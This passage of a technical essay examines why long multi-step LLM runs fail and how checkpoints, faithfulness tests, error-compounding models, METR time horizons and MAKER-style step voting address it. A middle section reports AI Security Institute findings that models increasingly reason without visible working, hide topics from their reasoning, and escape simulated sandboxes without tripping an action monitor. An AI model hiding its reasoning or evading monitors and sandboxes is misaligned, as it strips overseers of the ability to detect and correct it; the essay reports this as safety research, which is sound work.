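How much an interrupted run is worth depends heavily on whether partial work earns partial credit. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought at fixed numbers of tokens, then asked the model for a final answer based on what was left. The budgets were 100 to 800 tokens for planning trips and 200 to 1,600 for competition mathematics. A trip plan's score was the share of the requirements it met, such as the number of cities and the days in each, while a mathematics answer was either right or wrong. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, Grok-3 averaged 66.8 across all the budgets for trips and scored 74.7 at the largest. In mathematics, it averaged 11.1 and scored 24.0 at the largest. The average was slightly below the largest-budget score for trips and less than half of it for mathematics,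 although the mathematics problems were also much harder to begin with.

Even the 11.1 makes the mathematics curve look smoother than it is for any one user, because it averages over many problems, each of which goes from wrong to right all at once.

Zhang and colleagues summarize a whole curve in one number, the Anytime Index. If b₁ to b_T are the budgets and Q\*ₜ is the best score reached at any budget up to bₜ, then

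Anytime Index = Σ ½(Q\*ₜ + Q\*ₜ₊₁)(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) / [(b_T − b₁) · Q_max]

The sum is the area under the curve. Dividing it by the budget range and by Q_max, the best score any method can achieve, gives an index between 0 and 1. Suppose a model scores 20, 60 and 40 at 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and Q_max is 80. The best scores so far are 20, 60 and 60, so the area is 10,000 and the index is 10,000 / (200 × 80), or about 0.63.

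The last score in this example is lower than the one before it, but the drop does not affect the index. That is reasonable if the user can recognize the best earlier answer and keep it. A program can do this for trip plans by counting the requirements that each plan meets, but for a mathematics problem it would need the correct answer. Scores also drop in actual results. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 43.9 in mathematics across the budgets but scored only 32.0 at the largest, and its index of 54.4 (on a scale of 100) does not reflect this.

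Prompting can improve the early part of the curve. When Zhang and colleagues showed Grok-3 pairs of better and worse reasoning of the same length, its average for trips rose from 66.8 to 76.0. Training can also help. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the answer at the end of the full reasoning, so it doesn't specifically encourage reasoning that would support a good answer halfway through. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that cuts the reasoning off at one of several budgets and rewards the answer the model can give from there, which amounts to training the model to maximize the area under the curve.

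### Checkpoints and durable execution

In 2026, many agents (programs that let a model act through tools and see the results) run for days or weeks, so interruptions are normal. The simplest protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state from which a run can restart. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes durable execution, which goes further. The system that runs the agent records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the agent's program starts again from the beginning, but it reads the recorded results instead of repeating those steps. This rebuilds its state up to the point where it stopped.

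Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It asks suppliers for quotes, chooses one, waits perhaps two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, then tracks it for three weeks until the parts arrive. Suppose the agent's process crashes just after it sends the order.

| Step | Result in the record | What happens after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Request quotes | Three prices | The program reads the prices |
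| Choose a supplier (model call) | Supplier B | The program reads the choice |
| Ask the manager | Approved | The program reads the approval |
| Place the order | None, because the process crashed before saving the reply | The program places the order again |

The model call belongs in the record too. Responses are random samples, so a repeated call might choose supplier C, and the manager would then have approved a different order. Durable execution also works better with several small calls than with a single large call. If one call planned the whole purchase and the crash came during the response, the record would contain nothing from that call.

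The last row of the table shows how retrying a step can repeat its effect. The result is missing either because the order never reached the supplier or because the reply was lost. If the program tries again, the manufacturer may receive the parts twice, but if it doesn't, they may never come. A common solution is to number the order and record the number before sending the order. The supplier's system can then ignore a second order with the same number, if it checks for duplicates. The agent could also ask the supplier whether the order exists. None of this is necessary for a puzzle, where asking for move 400 again changes nothing outside the program.

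Prakash separates durability from correctness. A run can recover perfectly and still be wrong. If the model misread a quote and chose the most expensive supplier, every restart will restore that choice, which is the same kind of error as the legal but wrong move 400. The recorded facts may also be out of date. A supplier can raise the price after the agent has placed the order, or during the two days before the manager answers. Recovery works by running the program again, so if a developer changes the code while a run is waiting, the run's record may no longer match the program's steps. A careful agent therefore rechecks important facts before acting on them, especially after a long wait.

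### Checking the intermediate outputs

An intermediate output can help someone find a mistake as well as resume a run. A list of moves is fairly easy to check, since each move is either legal or not. Written reasoning is harder to use because a model can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with its answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

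*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether separate calls make reasoning more faithful. One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasoned about this in one response. In the second method, it divided the question into subquestions (what breed he is, how big that breed grows, how big a pouch is) and answered them all in the same response. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a separate call that did not contain the original question, and another call combined the answers.

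The researchers used an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. To test faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not relied on the reasoning. They also added misleading material to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measured how far accuracy fell.

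| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one response | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cut reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading material (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Separate calls lowered accuracy by about four points but gave the best result on all three tests of faithfulness. The middle column, where the model wrote subquestions in a single response, shows the effect of the format alone. The format accounted for most of the increase in sensitivity to inserted mistakes, but it did almost nothing for sensitivity to cuts and made the model easier to mislead. Those two results improved only with separate calls. The reason separate calls help with misleading material is fairly clear. If a call contains only a question about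 the size of a kangaroo's pouch, the user's wrong suggestion isn't there to affect the response.

Sensitivity to mistakes also has a drawback. If the final answer really depends on the subanswers, an undetected error in one of them is more likely to make the final answer wrong. Faithful steps are therefore more useful to someone who checks them, but riskier to leave unchecked.

These results are from 2023, and written reasoning has since become a weaker guide to what a model is doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that monitorability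 depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which covers a wider range of tasks, gives a separate estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is uncertain because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. The same researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

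OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects this ability to the quality of the base model. Models that predict text better can also work out more without writing it down, so OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

This matters for single-step calls because their steps are usually small. A person needs a few seconds to choose a move in Tower of Hanoi, far below these limits, so a current model can probably choose one without visible working. The call may therefore leave no reasoning to check, or only reasoning that the model did not need. The move and arrangement are still recorded, and a legality check works the same way whatever the model wrote before them.

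In its other tests, AISI looked at whether models can conceal information by keeping it out of their reasoning. When told to leave out a particular topic, recent models managed it better than earlier ones, though not reliably once the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without an explicit instruction.

Records of actions have limits too. In another test, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor had to judge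 whether an action was suspicious, which is much harder than checking whether one disk is smaller than another. It still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

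## How errors build up over many steps

Per-step accuracy, p, is the probability that the model gets one step right. It is the main factor in how many steps a run completes before its first error and how many errors a check has to catch.

### From one step to many

If a task has s steps and all of them must be right, the probability of success is p multiplied by itself s times:

success = p^s

A model that gets each move right with probability p = 0.99 solves the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes seven moves, in 93% of attempts. It solves the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, about once in 29,000 attempts.

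The horizon length is the number of steps a model completes without error at a stated success rate. To find it, set p^H equal to the success rate and take logarithms of both sides:

H = ln(success rate) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate and p = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 99% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
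| 0.9 | fewer than 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 223 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 2,231 | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors gets about ten times as far. To have an even chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disk puzzle right, a model would need an error rate of no more than one in about 1.5 million moves.

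*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and uses it to explain why progress on short tests can look slow. Few people would notice a gain from 99% to 99.5% accuracy on a benchmark of short questions, but it doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. Each further doubling needs a smaller gain than the one before.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. Any of these assumptions may be wrong. If errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs finish without any. For example, if average accuracy is still 99%, but half of all runs are perfect and the other half are right on 98% of steps, perhaps because the model misread an instruction at the start, then 62% of runs get through 69 steps, compared with the 50% that the formula gives. Accuracy can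 also differ between steps, so a few difficult steps may determine whether a run succeeds.

### What splitting the task changes

Dividing the task into calls doesn't get around the formula. If each call decides m steps, a call is entirely right with probability p^m, and the program makes s/m calls:

(p^m)^(s/m) = p^s

The m cancels out, so a thousand single-step calls are exactly as likely to succeed as one response with a thousand steps if p is the same in both. Splitting the task therefore improves accuracy only if it raises p, catches errors or allows recovery.

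Making one decision per call may raise p because each call has a short prompt and only one thing to decide. But it can also lower p. Cohen and Cohen found a drop from 97.5% to 91.0% when they moved steps into separate calls. By the formula, that drop would cut the 50% horizon from about 27 steps to about 7.

Catching errors can make a much larger difference. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of attempts, a program detects 90% of the wrong ones, and it asks again whenever it detects one. If e is the error rate and c the share of errors detected, the probability that a wrong step ends up in the record is

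e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

which here is about 0.1%. The 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 690 without any improvement in the model. This assumes that a repeated attempt is as likely to be right as the first. Where no check exists, a program can sample several answers and let them vote.

Recovery means returning to a correct state after an error has entered the record. It makes the run longer, so s is no longer fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task that requires twenty operations into a run of eighty. A very long run may therefore reflect repeated failures more than a long task.

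Recovery doesn't require separate calls, because a model can also notice and correct a mistake within a single response.

### LeCun's argument about tokens

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, applied the same formula to tokens in a talk at New York University in 2023. Large language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce each token from the ones before it. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the set of correct answers. Then a response of n tokens is correct with probability

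P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the chance of error per token, e, is 0.1%, a response of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concludes, in posts copied on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, so the solution would be models that are fluent without being autoregressive. His slide, quoted by PPC Land, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors".

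Most of the disagreement is about whether errors are independent and whether a model can recover from them. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but treats both as empirical questions, especially for systems that include a verifier. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked in that interview whether generation might correct itself.

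If a run can recover from errors, its chance of being on track levels off instead of falling toward zero. Suppose that at each step, a run that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one that has gone wrong has a 50% chance of recovering. In the long run, it is on track at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%, of its steps. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be about 1 in 23,000.

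In LeCun's formula, e is the chance that a token takes the response outside the set of correct answers, so its value depends on which responses count as correct. Suppose a response contains "17 − 5 = 11, no, 12" and ends with the right result. If it counts as correct, e is lower than the rate of slips. If only flawless responses count, e includes slips like this one, but leaving the set is then only weak evidence that the final answer will be wrong. The formula is alarming only if e is as high as the rate of slips and the slips can't be corrected.

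Another reply is that most tokens carry almost no risk, but this helps only if longer responses don't contain proportionally more of the risky ones. In "disk 3 to peg 2", the model could plausibly get either number wrong, while the words between them are nearly certain. Concentrating the same total risk on fewer tokens barely changes the chance that the whole response is correct. That chance is 37% if 1,000 tokens each have a 0.1% risk of error, and 36% if 20 tokens each have a 5% risk. The number of risky tokens can grow more slowly than the response when, for example, the extra length goes into explaining or checking a decision the model has already made.

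Meyerson and colleagues' solution to the twenty-disk puzzle contained no mistakes, although at 256 tokens per move it would come to about 268 million tokens, before counting the extra samples for error correction. Each accepted response passed only a move and an arrangement to the next call, so most of those tokens could not cause an error in a later step.

An error could still do harm by leading the model into text unlike its training data. Commenters on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* disagree about this. One side expects unfamiliar text to lead to wrong continuations, while the other replies that unfamiliar text need not be false or incoherent. An experiment can partly settle the dispute by giving a model a history full of mistakes presented as its own and measuring what it does next.

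### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues ran this experiment with a task simple enough to rule out planning and knowledge as causes of failure. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, adds them to the running total and reports the new total. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so it only has to carry out the steps.

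Each turn is one model call, with the conversation so far kept in the prompt. With one word per turn, these are full-history single-step calls. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, using 100 sequences for each. They told the models to report the total without any working.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences within 15 turns. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to make a mistake in more than half. By the formula, a 50% horizon of 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5%, so accuracy on the first step did not reliably predict accuracy on later steps.

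Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. The decline therefore does not come from one mistake making every later total wrong.

Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more steps, although the smaller ones could already do a single step. Models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, accuracy fell slowly. When they also had to look up the numbers, it fell much faster. Keeping a state up to date while also doing something else was evidently harder than doing either alone.

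### Planting errors in the history

The decline has two plausible causes. The prompt gets longer with each turn, and long prompts can reduce accuracy whatever they contain. The prompt also accumulates the model's own mistakes, which might lead to more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and set the share that were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

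When Sinha and colleagues used a history with no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its initial level, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in the history. Length cannot explain this further drop, because the history was equally long each time. They call it self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

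Larger models handled long histories better. Very large models without built-in reasoning, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors rose. This is likely because training on text rewards a model for continuing in the manner of what came before. The same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt can also lead it to continue a pattern of wrong answers.

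With reasoning on, however, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations, which the experiment doesn't separate. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the task, which may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. The second is that the program removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the conversation, so the model worked on each turn more independently.

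Even with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell when Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3 models a history with artificial working that contained errors. This result is less certain, because a planted error can be a wrong lookup or a wrong addition, and it is hard to control how convincing it looks. Telling models to check their previous total at each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text used up the context window (the maximum amount of text the model can take in) and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the checking itself.

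Removing the history worked better. Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns, and the shorter this window was, the longer the model kept going. This works because the model needs only the last total and the next word. With a very short window, the calls are close to state-only calls. But a wrong total still carries forward. If turn 40 produced 312 and the true total was 321, every later total will be off by 9, even if the model makes no more mistakes.

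The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general research questions). These figures are rougher than those from the running sum, because an agent that keeps repeating a bad search may be copying its own mistakes or may not know what else to try.

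### How many steps fit in one response

The same task can also test how well models do a whole task in one call, since a single turn can contain any number of words. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. When they had to answer immediately, none of the models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, could handle more than six words. With reasoning, they could handle far longer lists.

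| Model | Steps in one response at 80% accuracy | Per-step accuracy implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The right-hand column is only a way of comparing the results, because a model that reasons can check and correct its additions. The order of the additions also does not matter, so the task is less sequential than a puzzle. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices, where order does matter. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but the models could multiply substantially more with it.

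Sinha and colleagues also tested how many decisions to put in each call by keeping the total number of steps constant and dividing them into many short turns or a few long ones. No division was best for every model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very short or very long turns and failed badly in between. But every call included the full history, so more turns also meant more earlier answers in the prompt. The result is evidence against splitting as a remedy by itself, but it doesn't show how calls that included only the current state would have compared.

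### Compounding errors in imitation learning

The phrase "compounding errors" has a more exact meaning in research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the problem that the usual method trains the learner on situations the expert encountered, even though the learner's own actions determine which situations it faces once it acts for itself.

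Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver who always stays near the middle of the lane. It picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations in those recordings. Sooner or later it drifts toward the edge, where the recordings contain nothing to copy, so it may steer badly again and drift further. In the worst case, one mistake ruins every remaining step. A mistake at the first of T steps can then cost T, one at the second T − 1, and so on. Adding these up and multiplying by ε gives about εT²/2. The general bound, with J for the expected total cost of the learner (π) or the expert (π\*), is

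J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner would make 0.1 mistakes on average if it always stayed in familiar situations, but the bound allows an extra cost of up to 10.

Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to rely on its own previous output. The paper's formula matches a sequence of yes-or-no answers in which each answer depends on the last, so one error reverses every later answer until a second error reverses them back. At an error rate of 1%, it gives about 29 wrong answers in a sequence of 100. Errors also carry forward in Sinha and colleagues' running sum, so even at a constant error rate, the number of wrong totals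 grows roughly with the square of the length while wrong totals are still rare. Self-conditioning makes this worse by raising the error rate.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which trains the learner on the situations it actually gets into. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and these examples are added to the training data. The learner then trains on all the data, and the cycle repeats. In the steering example, when the program drifts toward the edge, the driver shows it how to get back.

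If ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

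In Tower of Hanoi, u depends heavily on how play continues after an error. After the legal but wrong move 400 in the ten-disk puzzle, a player who can solve the puzzle from any arrangement puts disk 1 back and loses two moves. Pushkin and Abbé's procedure, followed perfectly from the same arrangement, never reaches the goal. Instructions that work from any state may therefore help a loop of single-step calls more than a slightly higher p would.

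Language models face a similar mismatch. They first learn to predict the next token in text that people wrote, but when they generate, they continue their own text. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, including the mistakes, which resembles DAgger with a reward in place of the expert's labels. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models were less affected by earlier errors, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that training on their own responses was the cause.

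### Do agents have a half-life?

For real work, it is often unclear what a step is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant probability of failing in each minute of human time, like a radioactive atom with a constant chance of decaying. If h is the 50% horizon, then

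success(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is p^s with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that agents were bad at recovering from a failed subtask.

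Hamilton (2026) tested this on newer METR data with a curve that lets the failure rate change:

success(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's model if κ is 1, but if κ is lower, the failure rate per minute is lower in longer tasks. Hamilton found values of κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the human experts. These results persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord puts the typical κ for AI agents at about 0.6. The formula gives the following figures.

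| | κ = 1 (constant rate) | κ = 0.6 (AI agents) | κ = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at half the 50% horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Success at twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 32% | 15% | 5% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than Ord's first model predicted, but worse on short ones. METR's figures for later models, listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, show that the gap between the two horizons has indeed widened. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, a ratio of six to one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 12 hours and 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten to one.

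Part of that gap comes from METR's choice of curve. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the whole fitted curve (METR, 2026). When METR refit the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it was credited with more successes.

A falling failure rate also doesn't mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it proceeds. METR's data record whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong, and the long and short tasks are different tasks. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would also produce a falling rate overall. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives evidence of such a mixture. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always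 succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six runs per task, so if GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all six runs on only 1 task in 64 on average.

METR's finding doesn't contradict that of Sinha and colleagues, who saw accuracy fall during a run, because they followed individual steps of one repetitive task, while METR compares whole tasks.

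The time a task takes a human may be a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, rather than a count of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats it this way and explains the data about as well as a step count does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 METR tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. If each minute brought the same chance of failure, a 30-minute task would be much harder than a 2-minute one.

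The choice of curve matters most where users need high reliability. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord calculates that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter. Finding out which curve is right would take far more tests on easy tasks, because models rarely fail them.

Horizons have grown quickly. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, although the newer figure comes from an expanded set of tasks. That figure also measures hours of varied work, so it can't be converted into a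 new figure for the running sum.

Accuracy still falls with the number of steps in at least some tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event has to cause the next. As the number of stages grew to 13, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to about a fifth of its level on short sequences. It fell much less when the same model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for coding agents. Such a program lets a model run its code and see what happens between calls, so it may find a mistake before building on it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that feedback rather than from the program's other features.

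## Voting on single steps and discarding suspect ones

When no check exists for a step, a program can sample several answers to it and keep the one that leads by a set margin. This method, called step voting, is the main form of error correction in MAKER, the system Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi.

### How MAKER decides a move

For every move, the program goes through the same procedure:

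1. It builds a prompt from the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement.
2. It samples several responses to that prompt.
3. It discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, and samples another in its place.
4. It counts each remaining response as one vote for a move and the arrangement that follows it.
5. When one answer has k more votes than any other, it records the move and puts the new arrangement into the next prompt.

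With k = 3, voting on a step ends if the first three answers match. If one of them differs, the leading answer is ahead 2–1 and needs two more votes to win 4–1.

A vote covers the arrangement of disks as well as the move, so a response with the right move but a miscopied disk counts as a different answer. Errors in what passes from call to call can be as damaging as wrong moves. In the mathematical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a task divided among several calls succeeds with probability at most e^(−(L−1)h), where L is the number of steps and h is the loss at each handover between calls. For the twenty-disk puzzle, a loss of one in a million per handover limits the chance of success to 35%, and a loss of one in ten thousand makes success practically impossible, however good the voting is. MAKER keeps h close to zero by passing on the complete arrangement rather than a summary.

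### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that a sample is right with probability p and that all wrong samples give the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) · (1 − p)^n. Now swap every vote. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^n · (1 − p)^(n+k). The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever n is. Every winning sequence has a losing partner of this kind, so the same ratio holds between the total probabilities of winning and losing. Therefore

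P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With k = 3, the wrong answer wins one vote in 730 if p is 0.9, one in about 970,000 if p is 0.99, and one in about a billion if p is 0.999. Voting therefore helps an accurate model far more than a mediocre one. At p = 0.5, voting leaves accuracy at 50% for any k, and below that it lowers accuracy, for example from 40% to 23% with k = 3.

The worst case for Meyerson and colleagues is that all wrong samples give the same answer. When wrong samples give different answers, they split the vote, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if it is the most common.

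### The margin for a million steps

All s steps have to go right, so with one step per call the chance of a perfect run is the expression above raised to the power s. Setting this to a target t and solving for k gives

k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

For 1,048,575 steps and a target of 95%, the numerator is −16.83. The denominator is −2.20 at p = 0.9, −4.60 at 0.99 and −6.91 at 0.999. k is the quotient rounded up to a whole number.

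| Per-step accuracy | k by the formula | k used | Average votes per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.66 | 8 | 10.0 | 97.6% |
| 0.99 | 3.66 | 4 | 4.1 | 98.9% |
| 0.999 | 2.44 | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p. The lead therefore grows by an average of 2p − 1 per vote, so reaching a lead of k takes about k / (2p − 1) votes on average.

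At p = 0.99, increasing the vote margin from three to four would raise the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 98.9%.

Longer tasks need little extra voting per step. At p = 0.99, each additional vote of margin divides the error rate per step by 99, so a task can be 99 times as long for the same chance of success. A margin of three is enough for a thousand steps, four for a million and six for a billion. In general, the margin k grows in proportion to ln s, where s is the number of steps. The program collects roughly k votes at each step, so the total number of votes grows as s ln s. The votes on one step can run at the same time, so the running time grows only in proportion to s.

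### Does cost grow exponentially with the size of a chunk?

Meyerson and colleagues also use the formula to argue against deciding several steps in one call. If c is the cost of generating one step and m is the number of steps per call, they estimate the total cost as

cost ≈ c · s · k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1))

The term p^(m−1) makes this exponential in m. A response counts as a vote for the correct chunk only if all m of its steps are right, which happens with probability p^m. The incorrect chunk most likely to win has one particular mistake. Other responses contain mistakes that no other sample repeats, so the money spent on them is wasted.

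The algebra is correct, but the growth is slow at first. Here is the cost of each step as a multiple of its cost with single-step calls, if k stays the same.

| Steps per call | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 2.7 |

The cost rises sharply only when a chunk is long enough to contain several mistakes on average. At an error rate of one in a thousand steps, ten-step calls would cost 1% more than single-step calls by this formula. They would also repeat the instructions a tenth as often, a saving the formula leaves out because it treats a call's cost as proportional to its number of steps. So the formula is a strong argument against voting on whole-task responses with a thousand moves, but a weak one against small chunks.

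Even for large chunks, the exponential growth depends on counting two responses as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly from beginning to end. Suppose the program samples five ten-move chunks, whose first errors are at moves 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. No two chunks match, so all five are wasted under this rule.

But the program could compare the responses one move at a time. All five agree on moves 1 and 2, and move 3 wins 4–1. The program then has to drop the response that went wrong at move 3, because its later moves start from a different arrangement. The other four agree on move 4. At move 5 the vote is 3–1, a lead of only two when three is required, so the program stops. It can start the next round of calls from the arrangement reached after the four accepted moves.

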